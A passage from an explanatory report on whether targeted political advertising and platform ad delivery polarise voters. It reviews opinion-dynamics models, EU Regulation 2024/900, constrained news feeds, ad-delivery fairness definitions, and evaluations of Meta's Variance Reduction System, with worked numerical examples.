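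A simpler calculation shows why the two choices are connected. Suppose each candidate does best by offering the average policy wanted by the people who see their advertisements. If everyone reads one newspaper and its readers want a policy of 0 on average, both candidates offer 0. Now suppose the readers split between a left-leaning website, where the average is −0.6, and a right-leaning one, where it is 0.6. If the left candidate reaches 80% of their audience through the left-leaning site and 20% through the other, they offer that audience's average, −0.36. The right candidate does the reverse and offers 0.36. The candidates are now 0.72 apart, although no voter has changed their mind.

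A voter who wants −0.6 had no reason to prefer either candidate when both offered 0. Now one candidate is 0.24 away from that position and the other is 0.96 away. The voter has more to lose if the other side wins, so they might come to dislike it more without learning anything false or changing their view on any issue. If voters also adopt their own party's policies, their opinions could later form clusters as well.

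In an earlier working paper, *Spatial Advertisement in Political Campaigns* (2016), Prummer found that polarisation rises and falls with the electoral cycle. In the model, this happens because candidates adjust their policies as they turn to different groups of voters. Prummer also reports that polarisation increased as more people gained internet access, which fits the model's prediction that more precise targeting increases polarisation. Conversation among voters undoes this effect under the simple update rule, but not necessarily in Prummer's model. In a talk on the same research, Prummer reported that polarisation can increase when a campaign's messages spread further from voter to voter.

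The link with internet access is weak evidence for targeting in particular, because the internet changed news, fundraising and campaigning at the same time. In a model by Balart, Casas and Troumpounis (2022), parties can also move apart without finer targeting. Two parties that care only about winning choose their platforms before deciding how much to spend, and they move apart when advertising becomes more effective or voters become less politically aware.

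*The Politics of Personalized News Aggregation* (Hu, Li and Segal, 2019) models personalised news without advertising. A news service chooses what to show each voter to hold their attention, and voters decide whether the news is worth the effort. Candidates who want only to win still offer polarised policies, and the voters at the extremes are the ones who limit how far apart those policies are. Personalised news could therefore have the effect that Prummer attributes to advertising.

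Television is a real case of candidates following a change in voters' priorities. In the Niskanen Center's *How media incentives stoked the culture war*, the economist Aakaash Rao discusses research on American politics since the 1980s, which found that where cable news spread further, people came to see crime, immigration, race and gender as more important than the economy, and candidates eventually changed their behaviour to match. This supports the idea that media can divide parties through candidates' choices, but the cause was a broadcast medium rather than targeted advertising.

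Experiments on individual users cannot detect this route, because all the participants choose from the same candidates. To test Prummer's idea, researchers need to compare whole elections. They could check whether parties in the European Union that had relied heavily on targeting changed their policies more than other parties did after Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements there.

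### Measuring the strength of each influence

Most of the numbers in these models are guesses. For example, the 0.9 in Davidson and Ye's opinion formula means that one video moves Mia from 0.2 to 0.73, equivalent to 26 points on a 100-point scale. A six-minute conversation with a chatbot moved people only about four points. Davidson and Ye point out that many empirical studies support the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which their formula is based on. That evidence is a good reason to use the formula, but it doesn't establish how far a short video moves opinion.

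They also repeated their simulations with 0.2 in place of 0.9 (and 0.8 in place of 0.1). The effects were much smaller but followed similar patterns, so these do not depend entirely on extreme persuasion. Even with these values, the same video would move Mia by almost six points. A stricter test would use effects as small as those in the advertising experiments and check whether opinions still separate within a realistic time.

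In the simple rule, the final distance between the groups depends on the ratio of b to a, and researchers have measured b much better than a. Suppose one round lasts six weeks, and opinions on the scale from −1 to +1 have a standard deviation of 0.5. The 2020 experiment ruled out an effect on issue polarisation of more than 0.043 standard deviations, or about 0.02 on this scale. For a person at 0.3 who receives messages at +1, this would mean that b is no larger than about 0.03. The result is therefore compatible with either hardly any division or a very large one, because the groups can settle no further out than ±0.13 if a is 0.2, but could reach ±0.60 if a is 0.02.

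With a = 0.02 and b = 0.03, the groups would need about a year and a half of uninterrupted messages to cover half the distance. Campaigns usually stop after an election, and the population average then pulls the groups back together. If a is 0.2, the gap then halves in about three rounds, or 18 weeks.

The Hamburg study is one of the few that compare direct persuasion with its spread between people. The researchers inferred which neighbourhoods were socially connected from how the Spanish flu moved through the city in 1918. They found that the marches' indirect effects through these connections were about as important as their direct effects. If the same were true of online advertisements, experiments on individuals would miss about half of the total effect. But an advertisement that only one person has seen may not give neighbours something to talk about the way a march through their street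 does.

### Different causes of the same clusters

Even a model that reproduces real opinions exactly may have the wrong explanation for them. The populations in this table all have a = 0.2 and all end up with one group at 0.33 and the other at −0.33:

| What keeps the groups apart | Settings | Change in the gap per round if all messages stop |
|---|---|---|
| Strong opposing messages | b = 0.1 | Shrinks by 20% |
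| Weak opposing messages, with people mostly listening to their own group | b = 0.01, 90% of social influence from own group | Shrinks by 2% |
| Attachment to old opinions, without any messages | Groups started at ±0.5, with a weight of 0.4 on initial opinions | None |

Researchers can't tell these populations apart with a survey taken once the groups have settled. They would have to change the messages and follow the same people over time, and the result would depend on whose messages they changed. In the second population, the gap lasts only because of the messages. If researchers removed them for everyone, the gap would slowly close and everyone would eventually agree. But if they removed them for just one commuter, that commuter would still listen mostly to other commuters and would move only from 0.33 to 0.30. An experiment on individuals would therefore make it seem that the messages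 hardly matter.

Opinion clusters have many other possible causes. *Opinion Dynamics with Conflicting Interests* (Mellacher, 2021) lists assumptions that earlier researchers used to produce polarised opinions even when people's interests do not conflict. Besides bounded confidence, these include people who never change their minds, a preference for similar company, social rewards for saying what one's friends think, biased interpretation of new information, and a tendency to move away from the opinions of people one disagrees with. None of these requires targeted advertising, although targeting could add to any of them.

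In Mellacher's model, untargeted advertisements can leave opinions in clusters. One polluter uses its profits to advertise to 999 people who would be better off without pollution. In each round, a small share of them learn this, perhaps because of a heatwave, and the rest respond to advertisements and to one another. When the polluter advertised to people at random, opinions formed two clusters, one of people who had recently learned the truth and one around the median voter. Advertising to the people who agreed least with the polluter also produced two clusters, while advertising to the best-connected people produced a third cluster around them.

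Mellacher shows only one simulation run for each of these patterns, so the number of clusters might vary by chance. The comparison with random advertising is still right, because a modeller who simulated only the targeted campaigns would have found clusters each time and could easily have attributed all of them to the targeting.

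## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

Commuters and residents can end up equally far apart in their opinions for different reasons, so the same remedy may help in one town and do nothing in another. If the parties aim each advertisement at one group, limits on targeting options can help. If everyone is eligible to see every advertisement but the auction shows the groups different ones, the platform has to change how it delivers them. If people mostly listen to members of their own group, both steps may achieve little.

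| Where the problem arises | Remedy | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers' settings | Limits on targeting options | Different messages have more similar eligible audiences | Advertisers reach the same people through proxies or lists |
| Ad delivery | A limit on audience skew | Viewers resemble the eligible audience, and the neglected group sees more | Both groups see less |
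| Personalised feeds | A minimum share for each side's content | Groups read more of the same content | Users scroll past the additions |
| Hidden senders and campaigns | Labels, explanations and public archives | People can say who sent a message, why they got it and what others were told | Few people look at the information |

None of these signs involves opinions, so anyone who says that a remedy reduces opinion clustering has to measure opinions as well.

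### Limits on targeting options

In November 2019 Google announced that election advertisers could choose their audiences only by age, gender and location down to the postcode, or by the subject of the page or video next to the advertisement. They could no longer upload lists of voters or select people by their apparent politics. In January 2022 Meta removed targeting options that referred to sensitive subjects, including health, race, religion, sexual orientation and political beliefs, but let advertisers keep using custom and lookalike audiences.

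Google's limits are stricter for political parties. Most of the political ads that Facebook users saw in Allcott and colleagues' 2020 experiment were list-targeted, so removing sensitive interests would not have removed them. Advertisers could also still use proxies for sensitive categories. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (Dobber, Ó Fathaigh and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes how the Dutch party DENK reached immigrants by targeting people with a SIM card for cheap calls outside the EU, which a list of sensitive categories would be unlikely to include.

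Even Google's short list of options includes postcode, which is a proxy for politics because people with similar politics often live near each other. Suppose a city has two postcodes, and 80% of its Democrats but only 20% of its Republicans live in the first. If a party shows a different advertisement in each postcode, the dissimilarity index is 0.6. If the figures were 55% and 45%, the index would be 0.1. The same rule therefore lets campaigns separate voters much more effectively in some cities than in others.

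Researchers can test the effect of removing targeting options by taking a sample of campaigns from before and after the change, entering their settings into the advertising system and comparing the make-up of the eligible audiences. The number of options removed is a poor measure of the effect. Researchers should also look for the best remaining proxy, since advertisers will probably find it too.

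### The European Union's rules

Regulation 2024/900 of the European Union, on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, covers delivery as well as targeting. According to the European Commission, it has applied in full since 10 October 2025. A platform or advertiser may use personal data to target or deliver an online political advertisement only on three conditions:

1. The organisation responsible for the data collected it from the person concerned, so a party can't use a profile bought from a data broker.
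2. The person explicitly consented to the use of the data for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. Nobody uses special categories of data, such as political opinions, ethnic origin, religion or health, to profile the person.

The third condition is stricter than Europe's general data protection law, which, as Dobber and colleagues explain, treated political opinions as sensitive but let organisations use them with explicit consent. Consent is no longer enough for profiling in political advertising. A lookalike audience built from a list of party members would be hard to reconcile with this rule, because membership reveals a person's politics. It is less clear how far the rule covers proxies such as an interest in a television channel.

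The regulation also forbids using personal data to target anyone known to be at least a year below voting age. Parties may still write to their members and subscribers, as long as they don't use personal data to choose who gets which message. The three conditions apply only to personal data, so a party can still place an advertisement about milk prices on a farming website.

People who refuse consent must be able to use an equivalent service without political advertising. This protects their choice, but it could narrow the audience. Suppose 200 of a platform's 1,000 users follow politics closely and half of them consent, compared with a tenth of the other 800. The party can then reach 100 people who follow politics closely and 80 who don't. The first group makes up 20% of the users but 56% of this audience. Alice, who never watches the news, would probably refuse and never see the advertisement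 about university funding.

#### Google and Meta leave the market

There has been little chance to see how these rules work on the largest platforms. In November 2024 Google said it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the regulation took full effect, and Meta said the same in July 2025. Both companies blamed the new requirements. Meta also stopped advertisements on social issues, so charities and campaign groups lost that way of reaching people.

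If Europeans now see fewer targeted political messages on Facebook, that is because Meta stopped selling them, not because of the consent rules, which might have had a much smaller effect or none.

Critics had expected some of these problems. The encyclopedia article *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* lists complaints that the definition of political advertising was too broad, that the rules would heavily burden smaller companies and that democracy depended too much on dominant platforms such as Meta. Groups also warned that the rules could discourage speech about subjects that parliaments were debating, such as abortion and domestic violence.

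The withdrawal could help or hurt small parties. Dobber and colleagues argue that the cost of microtargeting favours large, well-funded parties. If so, small ones should gain from its disappearance. But a new party could buy tens of thousands of Facebook views for €500, which doesn't buy much television time. Established parties also have longer mailing lists and more followers. Without advertisements, a party's reach on these platforms depends on unpaid posts, which a personalised feed also selects by users' features.

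Surveys could help settle this. Suppose that the share of voters who remembered hearing from a small party fell from 30% in the campaign before the withdrawal to 20% in the campaign after it. In similar countries where the platforms still sell political advertising, the share fell from 30% to 26%. If the two groups of countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, the withdrawal would have lowered the share by an estimated six percentage points. Researchers would need the same figures for large parties to find out whether the gap between small and large parties had grown.

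The regulation also requires a public archive that keeps each online political advertisement for seven years after it last appears. The European Commission adopted the technical rules for the archive in April 2026 and is still building it. As long as Google and Meta refuse political advertising, the archive will contain little or nothing new from two of the companies that researchers most want to study.

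### Limiting how one-sided a feed can be

In the method that Celis and colleagues propose for personalised feeds, the platform goes on learning what each user likes, but only within limits. For every type of content i, such as liberal or conservative articles, someone sets a lower limit ℓᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ on the chance that the next item belongs to it:

ℓᵢ ≤ Σ pₐ ≤ uᵢ

Here pₐ is the chance of showing article a, and the sum covers all articles of type i. The limits apply from the first item to the last, and to every user. The faster of the two algorithms that Celis and colleagues tested works as follows:

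1. Keep an average of the clicks each article has received from this kind of user.
2. Most of the time, choose the mix of articles with the most expected clicks among all the mixes that respect the limits.
3. Occasionally, choose from a fixed mix that also respects them, to learn about articles it has rarely shown.
4. Record whether the user clicks, and update the average.

If each side's articles must make up between 25% and 75% of a feed, a Republican's feed can be at most 75% Republican and a Democrat's must be at least 25% Republican. The dissimilarity index between their feeds then can't exceed 0.5 in the long run. With two types of content, the maximum is always u − ℓ, the upper limit minus the lower limit.

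The cost in engagement depends on how much users dislike the additions. If a reader clicks on a share c₁ of articles from the preferred side and c₂ from the other, the limit lowers the click rate by

ℓ(c₁ − c₂)

The reader in the first section clicked on 12% of liberal articles and 10% of conservative ones. A lower limit of 25% on conservative articles reduces this reader's click rate from 12% to 11.5%, or by about 4%. If the reader never clicked on conservative articles, the rate would fall to 9%, a loss of a quarter. The limit therefore reduces clicks least for readers who already click on both kinds of article at similar rates, and these readers need it least.

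Celis and colleagues also simulated the method with records of 21 people who had read thousands of news articles in seven categories, such as science and sport. They assumed, pessimistically, that readers get nothing from a category they never choose. Based on their experiments, they give a rule of thumb that limiting the maximum difference between feeds to 1 − x costs about 20x% of revenue when x is below one half. A maximum difference of 0.6 would therefore cost about 8%.

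Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization*, built a news search engine with that maximum. By default each side got at least 20% of the feed, and users could move the limits with a slider. Letting users decide avoids the accusation that a company or government is choosing their politics, but the people with the most one-sided habits may be the first to turn the limits off. Kapoor and colleagues call the choice of limits an important open problem, and *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks* (2023) makes the same objection to fixed limits for each type of content.

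The platform could also meet the limits without showing Democrats and Republicans any of the same articles. The method allows complete personalisation within each type, so a Democrat's 25% could consist of articles by Republicans who criticise their own party, while Republicans see none of those articles. A check that counts only "liberal" and "conservative" items would miss this. Researchers should also compare the individual articles and record how long people spend on them, because people can skip articles that appear in their feeds.

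The simulations don't model opinions, so they can't show that the method depolarises anyone. The best evidence comes from Nyhan and colleagues, who cut the share of like-minded content by about a third and detected no effect on polarisation. Given the size of that cut, a modest limit looks unpromising as a way to depolarise people who already use a platform.

### Fairness rules for ad delivery

A platform that wants to correct audience skew first has to decide what would count as fair. Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, simulated several definitions for advertisements that people benefit from seeing, such as job offers:

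- *Statistical parity*: the advertisement reaches the same share of each group.
- *Equality of opportunity*: it reaches the same share of those in each group who would click on it.
- *Predictive parity*: the same share of viewers in each group click on it.

In one set of simulations where women were less likely than men to click, statistical parity cost the platform up to 4% of its revenue from the advertising spaces concerned, while predictive parity cost about 0.01%. A company that can choose its own definition of fairness therefore has a reason to prefer one that costs it little.

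In political advertising, the definitions that cost the platform little would hardly reduce the separation between left- and right-leaning users. Suppose 100 of 1,000 left-leaning users and 20 of 1,000 right-leaning users would click on a party's advertisement, and the platform shows it to exactly those 120 people. The platform satisfies equality of opportunity because everyone who would click sees the advertisement, and it satisfies predictive parity because every viewer clicks. Yet 83% of the viewers lean left. Only statistical parity requires the platform to show the advertisement to equal shares of the two groups.

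#### Making everyone worse off

Statistical parity has a different weakness, known as *levelling down*. The platform can make two groups equal by taking the advertisement away from the group that was getting it.

Baumann and colleagues found this where other advertisers valued women much more than men. In their simulation, a click on a job advertisement earns the platform about 20 cents, while showing the alternative advertisement earns about 3 cents for a man and 35 cents for a woman. The platform shows the job to the roughly 90 of 1,000 men whose chance of clicking is above 15%. It never shows the job to women, because even a certain click would earn only 20 cents.

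Now a regulator requires statistical parity. To show the job to one more man, the platform must also show it to one more woman. If each has a chance p of clicking, the platform earns 40p cents from the pair and gives up other advertisements worth 38 cents, so showing them the job is profitable only if p is at least 95%. Hardly anyone is that likely to click, so the platform earns the most by showing the job to almost nobody. This makes the groups equal, but 90 men lose an opportunity and no woman gains one.

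The researchers propose requiring the same total number of views as before. The platform then has to show the job to about 45 men and 45 women, and loses revenue as a result. They warn that a platform could still pass this cost on to advertisers unless regulators prevent it. A regulator should therefore ask for the number of people reached in each group and the price advertisers pay, as well as the difference between groups.

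### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta introduced its correction, the Variance Reduction System, under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, which had accused it of discriminating in how it delivered housing advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, by Imana and colleagues, describes how the system works. While a housing advertisement is running, Meta repeatedly compares the people who see it with the eligible audience. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. If a group's share of views is too low, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids in later auctions to bring that share closer to the group's share of the eligible audience.

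The settlement defines the difference as

variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

where the delivery ratio is a group's share of the advertisement's views and the sum covers all the groups. With two groups, the variance is simply the size of the audience skew. For advertisements with at least 1,000 views, Meta has to keep the variance at or below 10% in 91.7% of cases for gender and 81% for estimated race.

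The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the advertising that the eligible audience saw in the previous 30 days, so people who use Facebook a lot count for more. If women are half of the eligible people but saw 60% of those advertisements, an audience that is 60% female has a variance of zero.

#### What the settlement lets Meta do

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* identifies two further ways to meet the targets without treating people equally. The first is to show an advertisement repeatedly to the same person. If 100 men see it once each and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women each account for half the views.

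The second is to leave out the biggest campaigns. Every advertisement counts equally towards the target, whether it has 1,000 views or a million. The researchers found that the largest 19% of about 33,000 American political advertisements from 2024 had 79% of all views, so a platform could meet the 81% target while leaving most views uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta does this, and views of housing advertisements may be distributed differently. But the outside reviewer, whom Meta pays, could not easily detect it because the review relies on totals supplied by Meta.

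#### Results with real advertisements

The researchers tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical advertisements, half to study race and half to study gender. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. None of the advertisements was really about housing, so leaving the second one in each pair unlabelled broke no rule.

| | Without the system | With the system |
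|---|---|---|
| Race: tests with a variance above 10% | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Average number of people reached | Baseline | 9.8% lower |
| Average cost of reaching 1,000 people | Baseline | 12% higher |

For gender the system had less to correct, because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without it.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratio, so they estimated it from the average audience of the corrected advertisements. As a result, those advertisements may look closer to the target ratio than they are. The estimate for race is still credible because it is almost the same as the racial make-up of the accounts that Facebook had matched to the researchers' lists.

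A more serious finding is that both groups sometimes saw less of an advertisement with the system on. This happened in four of the six tests in which the researchers looked at each group separately, using a hair-care advertisement that Facebook tended to show to Black women. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025), an explainer from the American non-profit Upturn, also warns that Meta can meet its targets this way, because the settlement doesn't stop total views from falling.

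Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, but the correction seems much weaker there. With the housing label, 43% to 44% of the people who saw the hair-care advertisement were Black. With a job or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without correction. This comparison covers one advertisement and three audiences, but it is a good reason to ask Meta which targets it applies when no court requires them.

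The researchers also tested a simpler approach, in which they split a $20 budget equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Fairness therefore does not have to raise costs.

Splitting the budget requires knowing which group people belong to. *Into the Unknown* addresses this problem for public agencies, which may want to reach everyone entitled to a service but lack data on people's race or income. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal audiences. When Ali and colleagues gave Sanders's advertisement a separate budget for conservatives, it still reached far fewer of them than Trump's did. A campaign that wanted equal reach would have to spend more on the group that is harder to reach.

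### Archives, explanations and labels

Transparency measures leave audiences as they are and try to reduce the resulting differences in information. Each of the common ones gives different people different facts:

| Measure | Who learns something | What they learn | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad library | Journalists, researchers and rival parties | What a campaign told other people | Ask them to find contradictory promises |
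| Explanation to the user | The recipient | Why this message reached them | Ask which features the advertiser used |
| Sender label | The recipient | Who paid | Ask who sent the message |

An ad library can help even voters who never open it. If Carla shows Nina an advertisement about wind turbines and Omar one about parking fees, the mayor can look up both and tell Nina what Carla left out. This narrows the information gap between the campaign and the voter, but only if a rival or journalist checks the library and Nina hears what they found. How soon advertisements appear in the library also matters. EU law gives smaller publishers up to 72 hours to add them, so a campaign could run its last messages and win the vote before anyone can look them up there.

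Explaining the targeting could change what Nina infers from Carla's silence. If the platform tells her that Carla chose people who like wind turbines, she has a reason to wonder about Carla's positions on other issues. The European Union regulation requires political advertisers to disclose the groups they targeted, the features they used to include or exclude people, their reasons, and whether they used an artificial intelligence system. An explanation this long may be less useful than one clear sentence. To test an explanation well, researchers would show it to a random half of recipients and then ask all recipients what they believe about the candidate's other policies.

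In van Gils and colleagues' model, targeted lies don't change who wins if recipients can judge the sender's motives. A label naming the sender helps them do this, but only if they notice the name and know what the organisation wants. "Paid for by Citizens for a Better Tomorrow" gives voters a name without telling them what the organisation wants. People may also understand a disclosure and still not resist the message, as happened with the warnings that Carrella and colleagues tested.

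All three measures are weaker on delivery. Votta and colleagues point out that existing tools mostly cover an advertisement's content and intended audience, and neglect how the platform delivers it. The EU explanation must include information about delivery and the number of people reached, but it doesn't have to compare the people who saw the advertisement with those who were eligible to see it. Without that comparison, a voter or journalist can't tell whether the party or the platform left someone out.

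Researchers, journalists, election observers and political parties in the EU can also request information directly from companies that provide political advertising services. The companies normally have up to a month to reply and may give amounts as ranges. The information is useful for a study after the election, but it often arrives too late for a rival who wants to answer a misleading claim.

### Could a ban on tracking increase polarisation?

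Bondi and Rafieian (2023), in *Privacy and Polarization*, argue that privacy rules could push news publishers towards more extreme content. In their model, publishers choose both their content and their advertising, and readers choose what to read, partly according to their ideology. With *behavioural targeting*, publishers track readers and know each reader's type exactly. If the law bans tracking, publishers must use *contextual targeting*, which infers a reader's type from the content they chose. The ban makes content more extreme, whether there is one publisher or two, even though this can lose publishers readers and make readers worse off.

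An example with invented numbers shows why. A website can publish moderate articles, which attract 1,000 readers, or strongly left-wing ones, which attract 700. Advertisers pay 10 cents for an advertisement that matches the reader's politics and nothing for one that doesn't.

| Website's content | Readers | Share who lean left | Income with tracking | Income without tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
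| Moderate | 1,000 | 55% | €100 | €55 |
| Strongly left-wing | 700 | 90% | €70 | €63 |

With tracking, the website can match every advertisement to its reader, so it wants as many readers as possible and publishes moderate articles. Without tracking, its best guess is that every reader leans left. That guess is correct for 55% of the readers of moderate articles and 90% of the readers of extreme ones, so extreme articles earn more. They attract a group that advertisers can target without tracking, much as an angling magazine attracts people who buy fishing rods.

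The result depends on the assumption that without tracking, publishers can learn about their readers only from the content they choose. In practice, a newspaper may also know its subscribers' postcodes, ask them about their interests or sell space to advertisers who don't care about politics. If the newspaper could identify 75% of its moderate readers from such information, moderate content would earn €75, more than the extreme content could earn even with perfect knowledge. The website would also stay moderate without tracking if only 600 people read the extreme articles, because it would earn only €54 from them.

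The argument therefore applies best to a free news site funded by advertising whose value depends on readers' politics. It has little bearing on the EU regulation, which restricts the use of personal data in political advertising but lets a news site use that data for commercial advertising under the general privacy rules. The model also does not cover platforms such as Facebook, where most content comes from users.

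Researchers could test the prediction by scoring the slant of individual articles before and after a privacy rule takes effect. If the model is right, sites that depend on tracked advertising should become more extreme than similar sites that depend on subscriptions. A rise in extreme articles on both kinds of site would not be enough to support the model, because an election or war could cause it.

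### A before-and-after check

Governments and platforms may change targeting and delivery at the same time, so a study that looks only at viewers can't show which change worked. Suppose a country bans targeting by interest, and on the same day its main platform starts correcting skew in delivery. Before the changes, a party aimed an advertisement about childcare at people interested in parenting. Women made up 60% of the eligible audience and 72% of viewers. Afterwards, the party has to make all adults eligible. Women now make up 50% of the eligible audience and 57% of viewers, so their share of viewers has fallen by 15 percentage points.

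To divide this fall between settings and delivery, researchers can use the ratio

r = [v / (1 − v)] / [e / (1 − e)]

where v is the share of women among viewers and e their share of the eligible audience. If v counts people rather than views, r is how many times as likely an eligible woman was to see the advertisement as an eligible man. It was 1.71 before the change and 1.33 after it.

Subtracting one audience skew from the other, +12 from +7, would be simpler but can mislead. If r stayed at 1.71 and the eligible audience were 95% female, 97% of viewers would be female, a skew of only two points. New settings can therefore shrink the skew even if the platform treats men and women the same as before.

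The check has four steps:

1. Calculate r from the old campaign.
2. Work out who would have seen the advertisement with the new settings and the old r, using v = re / (re + 1 − e).
3. Run a neutral advertisement with fixed settings before and after the change, and ask the platform to leave it out of the correction. Any change in its r must come from something else, such as shops bidding more for women.
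4. Adjust for that change, and compare the result with the people who really saw the advertisement.

Suppose the neutral advertisement's eligible audience is half female both times, and the female share of its viewers falls from 55% to 53%. Its r then drops by about 8%, and reducing the party's old r of 1.71 by the same proportion gives 1.58.

| Situation | Eligible women | r | Women among viewers |
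|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 1.71 | 72.0% |
| New settings, old delivery | 50% | 1.71 | 63.2% |
| The same, after general changes in the market | 50% | 1.58 | 61.3% |
| After | 50% | 1.33 | 57.0% |

Of the 15 points, 8.8 come from the new settings, 1.9 from general changes in the market and 4.3 from the platform's correction. The 4.3 points also include the effect of any other change that affected the childcare advertisement but not the neutral one, such as a new picture. Researchers should therefore keep the content the same and repeat the check with several advertisements.

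They also need to count the people reached. If the advertisement had 10,000 viewers before the change and 6,400 after it for the same budget, the number of women fell from 7,200 to 3,648 and the number of men from 2,800 to 2,752. The audience became much more balanced even though slightly fewer men saw the advertisement.
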